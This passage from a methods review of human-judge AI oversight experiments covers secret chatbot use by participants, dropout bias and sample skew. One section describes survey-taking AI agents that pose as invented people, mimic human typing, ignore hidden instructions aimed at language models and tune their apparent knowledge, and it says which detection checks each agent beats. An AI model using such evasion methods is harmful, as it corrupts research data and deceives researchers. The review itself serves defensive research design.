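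| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 99 respondents to the basic survey | 8% on Prolific, 84% on MTurk |

Chat histories are the most direct evidence because they show what workers asked and when. They cover December 2022 to February 2026, and the rate of ChatGPT use per submission did not detectably rise in that time. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. This share can be much higher than the rate per submission because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study.

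The 1% figure may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It could also be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only the donors' ChatGPT use, and about three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month.

Oversight experiments probably attract more AI use than the average study. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT when a task was longer and paid more, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. A debate-judging task can be long, pay well and require both knowledge and reasoning. Earlier research that Xu and Malkin cite estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise text, which chatbots do well and many people find tedious.

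Gordon and colleagues looked more narrowly for software that takes the survey without a person. They found almost none outside MTurk, and the responses flagged on MTurk looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. They did not count people who read the survey and ask a chatbot for answers, but the study did find signs of such people, especially on open-ended or difficult questions.

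Prolific had a stake in this result. The company funded the study and built its detection tool, and Gordon and one other author work there, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The tool correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. A tool with a true error rate of about 2.4% on either group could still get a perfect score on samples of that size. The low rates on most platforms show that the tool seldom raises false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar agents it misses. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the tool.

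Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support, since they also found the lowest rate on Prolific and the highest on MTurk. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some of the tests proved useless because people often failed them. The researchers kept five that few people failed but many AI agents did:

- typing that is too fast, too regular or pasted in an inhuman way
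- a question that reveals abilities people don't have
- two hidden instructions, in transparent text that only software reads
- reCAPTCHA, a Google service that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks

Even so, 2.4% of the in-person participants failed at least one of the five tests. If the tests caught every agent, the share of agents on Prolific would be (6.0 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 3.7%. The difference between 6.0% on Prolific and 2.4% in person was not statistically significant, so the true share could be close to zero. Some of those who failed on Prolific may have been people who pasted text or looked something up, which nobody could easily do with a research assistant present. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against an individual. If 1% of participants were agents, the tests caught them all, and 2.4% of humans failed, only about 30% of the participants who failed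 would be agents.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, interpret the same results as evidence that agents are already corrupting the surveys that societies rely on. This worry is fair for MTurk, where removing the flagged respondents noticeably changed the average answer to a question about the ethics of using AI, but the Prolific figures don't support it.

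Xu and Malkin's 8% comes from four of 50 participants, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. Across all three versions of their survey on Prolific, they flagged five of 150 participants. They could not confirm that any of the five had used AI, and all five denied it.

Looser definitions of chatbot use produce higher figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's, but people also copy text to look up a word or save their work. In the main study, where the researchers blocked copying and pasting, 4.7% of participants tried to do one or the other.

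Many of the most alarming figures come from MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so these figures are now useful mainly for judging older studies.

### What agents can do and what they cost

Westwood's agent shows what a bot can do, but not how common such bots are. The program gives a language model an invented identity, with an age, income, education and home state, and stores its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It waits for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

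The agent also adjusted how much it seemed to know. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30.0% when posing as someone who had not finished high school. In an oversight experiment, such an agent might therefore answer with an accuracy that is believable for an unaided lay person. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and supply data to support it.

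Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey from a link is much easier than remaining on a platform. An agent on Prolific would also need a verified account and a believable history, and would have to get past checks that compare its behaviour across studies. They add that nobody can test Westwood's claims because he withheld his code. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. The objection about platforms is still a good one, because Westwood's experiments did not test entry to a platform.

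Zhang and colleagues tested agents with an extended version of Westwood's instructions. Their five tests caught every agent that worked alone, but only two-thirds of the runs in which a person helped the Atlas browser's agent. They also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could pass them. The tests never caught that agent, although the expert did not try to beat reCAPTCHA. But the agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that people finished in 8.2, and it would lose money, because each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1.

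The cost argument is already weakening. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports running nine agents 40 times each on a survey that had paid people £0.75. Three of the agents used free models and free software on a single powerful computer. They took between 5 and 10 minutes per survey, and each extra survey cost only electricity. The commercial agents cost from about 5 cents to $1.81 per survey.

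Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Logging paste attempts always caught two commercial agents but never the free ones, while a hidden instruction always caught the free agents but never the fully commercial ones. The runs date from January and February 2026, and the free models were small, so current agents may well do better. None of the agents had to pass a platform's identity checks, which may now be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

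### How a chatbot closes the gap under study

Many oversight experiments measure how much a protocol helps people who don't know the answer. If some people in the unaided group secretly ask a chatbot, the group looks better informed than it is and the protocol looks less useful.

Let p be the true unaided accuracy, b the chatbot's accuracy and c the share of responses that come from the chatbot. The experimenters then observe

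observed accuracy = (1 − c)p + cb.

Suppose participants working alone would get 60% of questions right, a chatbot would get 95% right, and 10% of the submitted answers come from the chatbot. The observed accuracy is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95%, or 63.5%. The error of 3.5 points is 10% of the gap between the chatbot's accuracy and the participants', so it grows with that gap. Oversight researchers deliberately choose questions on which the gap is large. In an opinion survey, the same 10% might change the average very little.

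Suppose the protocol truly raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. The table shows the gain that the experimenters would measure.

| Responses from the chatbot | Observed unaided accuracy | Measured gain if only the unaided group uses it | Measured gain if both groups use it equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 1% | 60.4% | 9.7 points | 9.9 points |
| 5% | 61.8% | 8.3 points | 9.5 points |
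| 10% | 63.5% | 6.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 20% | 67.0% | 3.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 30% | 70.5% | −0.5 points | 7.0 points |

If chatbot use were at the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed, the error would be negligible. If it were 10% in the unaided group alone, the experiment would need about 2.4 times as many participants to detect the smaller measured gain, and would still underestimate the true gain. Chatbot use could plausibly be higher in the unaided group because those participants have more reason to look for help.

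A single chatbot user matters more in a study with few judges. If each judge has a 5% chance of being a regular chatbot user, a study with 21 judges has a 66% chance of including at least one, and each such judge would supply about 5% of the judgments.

Hiding the text from judges offers some protection if a chatbot doesn't know the text and can't find it online. But a judge can still paste the debate into a chatbot and ask who won, which would pull the results towards those of a model judge and can exaggerate a protocol's advantage. If Khan and colleagues' strongest model judge had secretly supplied 10% of the human verdicts, accuracy would have fallen from 88% to 86.8% in debate and from 78% to 75.6% in consultancy, increasing debate's lead from 10 points to 11.2.

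### What each countermeasure catches

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | People opening many accounts | Sold accounts, substitutes, chatbot use |
| Keystroke, paste and tab records | Pasted answers and many agents | Answers read from a phone |
| Video items | Simple bots | Agents that process sound and pictures |
| Screen recording | A chatbot on the recorded screen | A second device, or a substitute |
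| Vetting workers across studies | Habitual chatbot users | New accounts and occasional users |
| Explicit rules on AI use | Misunderstandings and some commercial agents | Anyone willing to lie |

Keystroke and paste records are the best-tested of these, but they work better for essays than for verdicts. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A judge who reads a chatbot's answer and clicks the matching option pastes nothing into the study. The page can record the judge copying the question, but not photographing the screen. Asking for a typed reason with every verdict gives the team more to examine.

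Switching tabs is weak evidence that a participant used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin flagged people who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open questions, which classified 79.9% of participants correctly. But they suspected only 46 of the 199 participants of using a chatbot, so flagging nobody would have classified 77% correctly. The suspected chatbot users were not faster than the others, so a minimum completion time would not have caught them.

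Blocking copy and paste can make answers worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. They recommend letting participants paste and recording when they do.

Written answers can reveal AI use, but not reliably. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text online. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model, most often because of the writing style. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that automatic text detectors easily caught careless AI use but did little better than chance against agents imitating a particular person. Combining several traces of behaviour worked better.

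This seems to conflict with Rilla and colleagues, who found that open answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. But they measured the distance between the average agent and the average person, using thousands of human answers to the same question for comparison. Two groups can have very different averages while many individual answers remain hard to classify. A new study would also have no comparable set of genuine human answers unless the team collected one under supervision.

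Video items offer less protection than they used to. Westwood's agent converts the sound to text, captures a frame every three seconds and has a language model describe each one. None of the five tests that Zhang and colleagues kept involved sound or video.

Screen recording is more intrusive but suits long, well-paid work. Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers not to use ChatGPT or similar systems and required a recording of each search. The two best people in the group without AI advice outscored everybody else, which might have looked suspicious, but the recordings let the researchers see how they had done it. Copying GPT-4's answers would not have produced such high scores, though copying a newer chatbot's might.

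Vetting workers across studies could prevent most ChatGPT use while excluding few workers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the 5% of workers who used ChatGPT on the most submissions lowers the rate of use from 1.00% to 0.40%. The platform would have to do the vetting, because a single research team rarely sees enough of a worker's submissions to identify these people. Researchers would also have to report them. Workers used ChatGPT in 60 submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and they were paid for all 60.

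According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, nobody has independently tested platforms' countermeasures against people trying to beat them. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advertises "bank-grade ID verification" and a detector that identified AI agents with 100% accuracy in testing. Prolific offers researchers double their money back for an AI agent, but only if its own detector flags the submission, so researchers get nothing for agents the detector misses. The guarantee also excludes Prolific's separate check for chatbot use, which covers only pasting into free-text answers.

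Explicit rules about AI use are easy to add and may help. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number they flagged fell from four in 50 to none, though the difference was not significant. The request also stopped some agents. Anthropic's Claude refused to complete that version of the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's agent completed it in only seven of 30. Google's Gemini refused every version. In an oversight experiment, the rule needs careful wording because one group may have an AI assistant as part of the study. "Use only the assistant on this page" is clearer than "do not use AI".

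Teams should pay people who fail an AI test unless the evidence is overwhelming, since many will be innocent. The team can still exclude their responses from the analysis under a rule fixed in advance and applied equally to all groups.

A team can also estimate the amount of chatbot use without accusing any individual. It could add a few four-option questions so obscure that supervised participants score 25% by guessing, while a chatbot scores 95%. If online participants get 32% right, the estimated share of answers that came from chatbots is (32 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 10%. With 200 participants answering four such questions each, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 15%. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because someone who uses a chatbot for one question will probably use it for others.

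The team can then solve the contamination formula for the true unaided accuracy:

p = (observed accuracy − cb)/(1 − c).

If the observed accuracy is 63.5%, b is 95% and c lies between 5% and 15%, the true figure is between about 58% and 62%.

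## No-shows, dropout and unequal dropout between groups

Even honest and attentive participants can distort an experiment's results by not finishing it. Attrition is the loss of participants between enrolment and the end of a study. Some people never start, some leave midway, and some skip individual questions. Researchers also remove people, for instance for failing a check, and should count these removals separately because the decision was their own. For example, Khan and colleagues screened out nine of the 30 contractors they recruited before the main test, so those nine were not dropouts.

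### When a missing participant matters

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment in which people talked aloud with an AI system, accounts for everyone who accepted the study on Prolific.

| Stage | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the study | | 1,082 |
| Never entered the survey | 192 | 890 |
| Left before the first attention check, or failed it | 20 | 870 |
| Did not complete the study | 186 | 684 |
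| Withdrew their submission or ran out of time | 42 | 642 |
| Removed by the researchers, some for technical failures | 26 | 616 |

The loss is 43% of those who accepted, or 29% of those who passed the first check. It is 21% if we count only the people who passed that check and then did not complete the study. Dropout rates from two papers are comparable only if both start counting at the same point.

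The 192 no-shows had not seen any of the conditions, so their absence can't have made one group different from another. It could still have made the whole sample less typical, for example if busy people accept studies and then forget them. Dropout after random assignment is more serious because the assigned protocol may have caused it.

| Who leaves | Effect on the study |
|---|---|
| People who have not yet been assigned to a group | Smaller and perhaps less typical sample |
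| A random selection from each group | Smaller sample |
| The same kind of people, in equal numbers, from each group | Fair comparison, but only for the kind of people who stay |
| Different kinds or numbers of people from each group | Possibly biased comparison |

Skipped questions are easy to overlook because the participant still counts as having finished. A judge who answers 40 of 48 two-option questions and gets 32 right scores 80%. Guessing on the other eight would lower the expected score to 75%. If one protocol makes it easier to skip hard questions, its judges will look more accurate than they are.

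Missing answers to background questions can also shrink an analysis. Nine of the 106 freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment did not answer questions about their experience and English, so the researchers left them out of their main statistical model. They also fitted a model without those questions, which included all 106 freelancers and gave the same pattern of results.

A team can keep the answers of people who leave early. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), only 76 of 315 judging sessions were completed, but the researchers also used the unfinished ones, for a total of about 2,000 judgments. People who stayed longer gave more judgments and so had more influence on the result. For the participants who wrote the texts, the paper's completion figures include the number who finished in each group (9 and 12) but not the number who started, so readers can't tell whether dropout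 was unequal.

### How many people need to start

If a share r of the remaining participants completes each session, a study with k sessions keeps rᵏ of its starters. To end with F finishers, it needs

N = F/rᵏ

starters. At 95% per session, 73.5% remain after six sessions, so 100 finishers need 137 starters. Even then, there is about a 40% chance of ending with fewer than 100 through bad luck. Starting with 148 people lowers that risk to about 4%.

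Retention varies too much across published studies for 95% to be a general rule. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 novices to attend a laboratory for eight weeks. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had Prolific participants talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested an AI fact-checking assistant and invited participants back ten days later.

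| Study | What it required | Started | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first wave | 48 questions over several weeks | 70 planned | 67 | 96% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily sessions | 1,147 | 999 | 87% |
| Hong and colleagues | 39 four-hour sessions | 153 | 128 | 84% |
| Churina and colleagues | Two sessions | 961 | 601 | 63% |

Hong and colleagues counted participants as having finished if they attended at least 35 sessions or succeeded at every task early. If the study had kept only 95% of people per session, about 21 of the 153 would have remained at the end. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study. Recchia and colleagues paid for each completed question and chose people who had already done well on a trial task. Both studies kept more people over several weeks than Churina and colleagues did over ten days.

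Students may be harder to keep. In *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026), only 11 of 81 participants answered all four rounds of a survey, although some had joined too late to do so. Participants who labelled more statements as negative in their first round were less likely to return, so the later rounds had a different mix of people.

It usually makes sense to allow separately for dropout at the first session. Of the 1,381 people who completed Akbulut and colleagues' intake survey, 17% never started the daily sessions, and another 40 people started the first session but did not finish it. After that, only about 2.5% dropped out per session. Participants received up to three reminders for each session and a $4 bonus for completing all five. At these rates, about 139 people would need to complete the intake survey for 100 to finish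 the study.

Live experiments lose data faster because one departure can end the session for everyone. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), 233 people who had got through the early stages left before the final round, 149 of them because someone else in their group had dropped out. A live debate between two people with a human judge has the same weakness, which recorded debates avoid. If each of the three people has a 95% chance of staying, the live debate has an 86% chance of reaching a verdict.

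### How a tedious protocol can look more accurate

In a hypothetical experiment, two protocols work equally well. Each is assigned 50 strong judges, who are right 80% of the time, and 50 weak judges, who are right 60% of the time. Everyone finishes the first protocol, and average accuracy is 70%. The second protocol is so tedious that 40 people drop out.

| Who leaves the tedious protocol | Strong judges left | Weak judges left | Measured accuracy |
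|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strong and 20 weak judges | 30 | 30 | 70.0% |
| 10 strong and 30 weak judges | 40 | 20 | 73.3% |
| 30 strong and 10 weak judges | 20 | 40 | 66.7% |

The tedious protocol appears to beat the other by 3.3 points if frustration mostly drives out people who find the task difficult, and to lose by the same amount if it mostly drives out people with better things to do. The dropout rate is 40% in every row, so readers can't tell from the rate alone which way the result is wrong.

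Selective dropout has produced absurd experimental results. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, saw 30% to 50% of online participants quit some standard psychology experiments. In one of their demonstrations, people who wrote about eyeliner appeared to weigh about 23 pounds less than people who wrote about aftershave. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, attributes this gap to dropout, which left more women in the eyeliner group (43%) than in the aftershave group (30%). But if men weigh about 30 pounds more than women on average, that 13-point difference accounts for only about 4 pounds. The rest must come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed.

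Their study of gun control is closer to an oversight experiment because its result looked believable. Half of the 198 participants had to explain their position in writing, and 36% of them quit, compared with nobody in the other half. Most of the quitters opposed gun control, so writing an explanation appeared to make people more supportive of it. The researchers knew the quitters' views because they had asked everyone for a position beforehand.

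Dropout after assignment is often much lower in single-session studies on modern platforms. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested about 77,000 people on Prolific and lost between 1.7% and 3.5%, with some evidence that dropout differed between groups.

A longer protocol can still cause unequal dropout on Prolific. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked people to distinguish true claims from false ones after one of five briefings. Two of the briefings described common persuasion strategies and included practice exercises. In those two groups, 85% of participants finished, compared with 92% in the others, and most of those who left did so on the briefing pages. Finishers in the two groups also scored slightly higher on a reasoning test (about 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1). This is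 consistent with weaker judges having left, but the difference could be due to chance.

Careful participants sometimes drop out more often than careless ones. In *Data Replicada #6*, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated an experiment in which participants wrote about either three times when resources were scarce or three things they had done last week. Many more people dropped out of the scarcity task. Among those who stayed in it, 23.4% gave careless or senseless answers, compared with 11.1% in the other group. Joe and Leif suspect that honest people gave up when they couldn't think of three examples, while dishonest people wrote anything and continued. The original researchers replied that their own data had no such imbalance. The same could happen in consultancy if judges must write probing questions, since a careless judge can type "are you sure?" every time.

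In Churina and colleagues' study, the participants who had checked claims without the AI assistant had the highest dropout and also appeared to be the most accurate. Only 46% of them came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% in the other three groups. On new claims, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 59% to 61% for the others.

Dropout probably can't explain that whole lead. If the self-checkers had returned at the 67% rate of the control group, which read unrelated news, 69 more of them would have come back. Those 69 would have had to average 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible verdicts, to pull the group down to the control group's 61%. But if they had averaged 50%, the lead would have shrunk from 16 points to 7. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers added the self-checkers in a later phase without random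 assignment.

### When people avoid working without AI

Many oversight experiments need a group that works without AI, and such groups are becoming harder to fill. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured how AI tools affect software developers' speed. It asked 57 developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

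Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One did not submit tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

The comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain, because developers opted out or withheld tasks before random assignment. But it leaves out the cases where AI would help most. If a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI would save one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, it would save 26% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem, because they make the completed tasks differ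 between the two conditions.

METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had taken part in its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, and METR thinks they probably understate the true speed-up. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do unpleasant tasks.

An oversight experiment could lose data in the same way if unaided judges refuse the hardest questions. Having each judge work under every condition might not solve this, since METR's study still had this problem even though its developers worked both with and without AI. Assigning the questions is safer than letting participants choose them.

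### Analysing people in the groups they were assigned

Researchers usually guard against biased dropout by analysing all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they completed the protocol. Hong and colleagues did this and also reported results for only the participants who met the attendance rule. The two sets of results differ most clearly for the task of growing cells in a laboratory.

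| Who counts | Success with language models | Success with internet only | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.5 points | 0.059 |
| People who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12, but the result is statistically significant only when the analysis excludes these people. The analysis that includes everyone is the better guide to what happens when people get access to a language model, because there will always be some who stop using it.

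In that trial, researchers could reasonably count someone who left without growing the cells as unsuccessful. The same rule makes less sense for judge accuracy, because a judge who leaves without giving a verdict has not given a wrong one. Researchers who measure it have to consider what the missing verdicts might have been.

A hypothetical experiment assigns 100 judges to debate and 100 to consultancy, with one question each. In the debate group, 90 finish and 72 of them answer correctly. In the consultancy group, 75 finish and 54 of them answer correctly. Accuracy among finishers is 80% in debate and 72% in consultancy, a difference of 8 percentage points. The table shows how this difference changes depending on how the analysis counts the missing judges.

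| Method | Debate's lead |
|---|---|
| Leave out missing judges | 8 points |
| Count every missing verdict as wrong | 18 points |
| Count half the missing verdicts as right | 10.5 points |
| Lee bounds | 4 to 24 points |
| Worst-case bounds | −7 to 28 points |

Counting missing verdicts as wrong favours whichever protocol keeps more people, even though it looks strict. Counting half of them as right makes more sense if the judges who left would only have guessed. Both methods assign a single value to verdicts nobody observed, while bounds give the full range of results the data allow.

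Lee bounds, a method from the economist David Lee, compare only the judges who would have finished under either protocol. The method assumes that the protocol affects dropout in one direction only, which here means that everyone who finished consultancy would also have finished debate. The debate group then contains 15 extra finishers who would have left consultancy, but nobody knows which ones. If all 15 were right, removing them leaves 57 correct verdicts out of 75, or 76%, and debate leads by 4 points. If all 15 were wrong, removing them leaves 72 out of 75, or 96%, and debate leads by 24 points.

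The assumption can fail, for example if debate drives away people who dislike reading long arguments while consultancy drives away people who dislike asking questions. Some people who finished consultancy would then have dropped out if assigned to debate, and the true lead could lie outside the Lee bounds. This could happen even if dropout rates were equal.

Worst-case bounds make no assumption about why people left. They include all 200 judges and require only random assignment and that each missing verdict is either right or wrong. The lowest estimate counts all 10 missing debate verdicts as wrong and all 25 missing consultancy verdicts as right, giving 72% for debate and 79% for consultancy. The highest does the reverse, giving 82% for debate and 54% for consultancy. The difference between the groups therefore ranges from −7 to +28 points. The width of this range, 35 points, is the sum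 of the two dropout rates, so the bounds quickly become uninformative as more people leave.

None of these ranges allow for sampling error. With so few judges, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 6.7 points, so even without dropout the result would be weak evidence that debate is better. Dropout and sampling error also make Guo and colleagues' results uncertain. Their full briefing increased the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. Lee bounds put the increase between 0.05 and 0.43, so dropout alone could not reverse it if the assumption held. After allowing for sampling error too, the range was −0.28 to 0.76.

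Many researchers only test whether dropout differs significantly between groups. *The AI's Poker Face*, for example, took a p-value of 0.064 as no evidence of a difference. Such a test can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. If 90 of 100 judges finish one protocol and 82 of 100 finish the other, the difference is not statistically significant, but the Lee bounds on a right-or-wrong outcome can still be about 10 points apart. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) went further by repeating its main analysis without a group that had somewhat higher dropout than the control group (11.6% compared with 7.9%). The result was nearly the same without that group.

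Bounds are usually unnecessary when dropout is very low, although even a few dropouts can matter to a borderline result. In Recchia and colleagues' first wave, participants given the AI's suggested research questions did slightly worse than those without them (72% and 74%, p = 0.027). Three people failed to finish. If all three had been in the group with suggested questions, and each would have scored 12 points above that group's average, including them would have raised the group's accuracy by only about one point, but the difference would probably no longer have been significant.

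### Preventing dropout, in order

1. Run a trial session before random assignment. It should include the most tedious part of any protocol, so that people who can't stand it leave before the groups exist. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training first. A trial may not remove the whole problem: in a follow-up with 2,101 people, Joe and Leif added a warning and a vowel-counting chore before assignment for half of them. This cut dropout sharply, but the scarcity group still lost more people. Practising the actual task might have worked better than counting vowels.

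2. Tell applicants honestly how long the study is, how dull it may be, and whether they might have to work without AI. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by explaining why quitting harms a study and having people write out a promise to answer the open-ended questions. Hong and colleagues turned away anyone who refused random assignment. Participants must still be free to leave, and Hong and colleagues paid them for the time they had spent.

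3. Recruit reserves at the start and randomly assign them along with everybody else. Recchia and colleagues made up for the three missing people by increasing their second wave from 36 to 39. Adding reserves only to the group that lost more people would hide the imbalance without correcting it.

4. Make the groups' work equally long and equally demanding. Guo and colleagues' full briefing brought the median session to 33 minutes, compared with 26 for no briefing. They suggest giving the comparison group a placebo briefing of the same length. Software failures can also create unequal burdens. In the second study in *Just the Facts* (2026), 5.1% of people left the main group that talked with an AI system, compared with 0.8% in a group that received a single message. Some had left after the AI failed to respond, but the main group's dropout was still 3.7% without them.

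5. Record where people leave, and follow them up. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the researchers classified each unfinished response by the last page submitted and compared dropout from the last page that all groups shared. Teams should also ask their own background questions before assignment. Guo and colleagues could not calculate tighter bounds because Prolific hides the demographics of people who withdraw, and 86 of their 91 dropouts had done so.

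A short, paid follow-up can recover some of the missing verdicts. In the example with 100 judges per group, suppose the team sends the same question and transcript to everyone who left. If 6 of the 10 missing debate judges and 15 of the 25 missing consultancy judges give verdicts, 4% of the debate group and 10% of the consultancy group are still missing, and the worst-case range narrows from 35 points to 14.

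## Skew in age, language, education and experience

Even if a study keeps every participant, its sample may not represent the target population, because recruitment pools rarely do. This mismatch, called skew, biases a result only if the overrepresented people judge differently from everyone else.

### Who is in the pools

One undated Prolific web page advertises more than 200,000 active participants, while another, *Get authentic data for your research in hours, not weeks*, advertises more than 300,000. Sehgal and colleagues give more precise counts for three countries and compare them with the 2,500 people who took their survey in July 2026.

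| | Active workers | Share of the three-country pool | Survey participants | Share of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 101,954 | 61% | 601 | 24% |
| United Kingdom | 53,504 | 32% | 1,779 | 71% |
| Canada | 12,785 | 8% | 120 | 5% |

The survey had no quotas and opened during the British morning, when most Americans were asleep. Sehgal and colleagues think this partly explains why British workers took most of the places. A team can avoid the problem by reserving places for each country or releasing them in batches through the day.

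Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, compared three online samples of 800 Americans with a Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 randomly selected adults. Two of the three samples came from Prolific, which had matched one of them to the census on age, sex and race.

| | US adults (Pew, weighted) | Prolific, matched | Prolific, gender-balanced only | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 20% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
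| Aged 65 or over | 20% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| High school education or less | 38% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| College graduates | 30% | 53% | 52% | 66% |

Matching mostly corrected the age skew but did not change the education skew. Prolific's age profile may have changed since 2022. In Sehgal and colleagues' survey, 17% of participants were 55 or older, and the sample broadly resembled the active pool in each country.

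Frequent participants also fill a disproportionate share of study places. Suppose that 80 of 100 workers take two studies a week and the other 20 take 20 each. The frequent workers then fill 400 of the 560 places, or 71%. Sehgal and colleagues' survey shows a skew in this direction, since workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three countries.

People who have done a task before may respond to it differently, even if they don't remember doing it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. Damer (2016) cites evidence that such experience can shrink measured effects, and announces a Prolific filter for the number of studies a person has completed.

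The number of studies a person has completed is a crude guide for an oversight experiment, because answering a thousand consumer surveys doesn't teach someone to judge a debate. But a person who has judged ten debates may already know that one side is usually lying, or may have seen the same benchmark question. Teams should ask applicants directly whether they have judged debates or seen the benchmark's questions before.

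### Who has supplied human feedback

The people who rate AI systems' answers tend to be young, educated and English-speaking. Examples include the crowd workers who supplied Anthropic's feedback data in 2022, described in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), and the raters for DeepMind's early chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). More recent examples are the people who compared AI-generated images for *HPSv3* (2025) and those who compared human and AI answers to moral dilemmas for *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026).

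| Raters | Country and language | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | All in the United States | About 80% aged 45 or younger | Over 70% with an undergraduate or master's degree |
| Sparrow, 2022 | All in the United Kingdom, with English as first language | 72% under 45 | Not compared here |
| *HPSv3*, 2025 | Not compared here | 89% aged 18 to 40 | Not compared here |
| Moral dilemmas, 2026 | 34% British, 25% American | 64% under 45 | All with at least an undergraduate degree |

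The skew is similar among people who label text. All the annotators for *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) spoke English as their primary language, and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree.

Some newer projects try to correct the imbalance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between model answers. It includes subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but not on education or politics.

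Contractor firms do not always share details about the people they hire. Appen supplied 25 annotators for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a fact-checking dataset, but did not share their locations or nationalities. Before signing a contract with such a firm, a team should secure the right to ask participants for these details directly.

If the target population is today's paid raters, a sample of young graduates may be the right one, and matching it to the census would make it less accurate.

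### How filters and fraud screens add skew

Each entry requirement selects for something besides quality. Khan and colleagues required fluent English, which excludes many people who will oversee AI systems in other languages. The desktop-only rule in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment excluded people who own only a phone, who are probably poorer on average. Khan and colleagues found their contractors through referrals, which tend to bring in people who are alike, as does recruiting experts through personal contacts.

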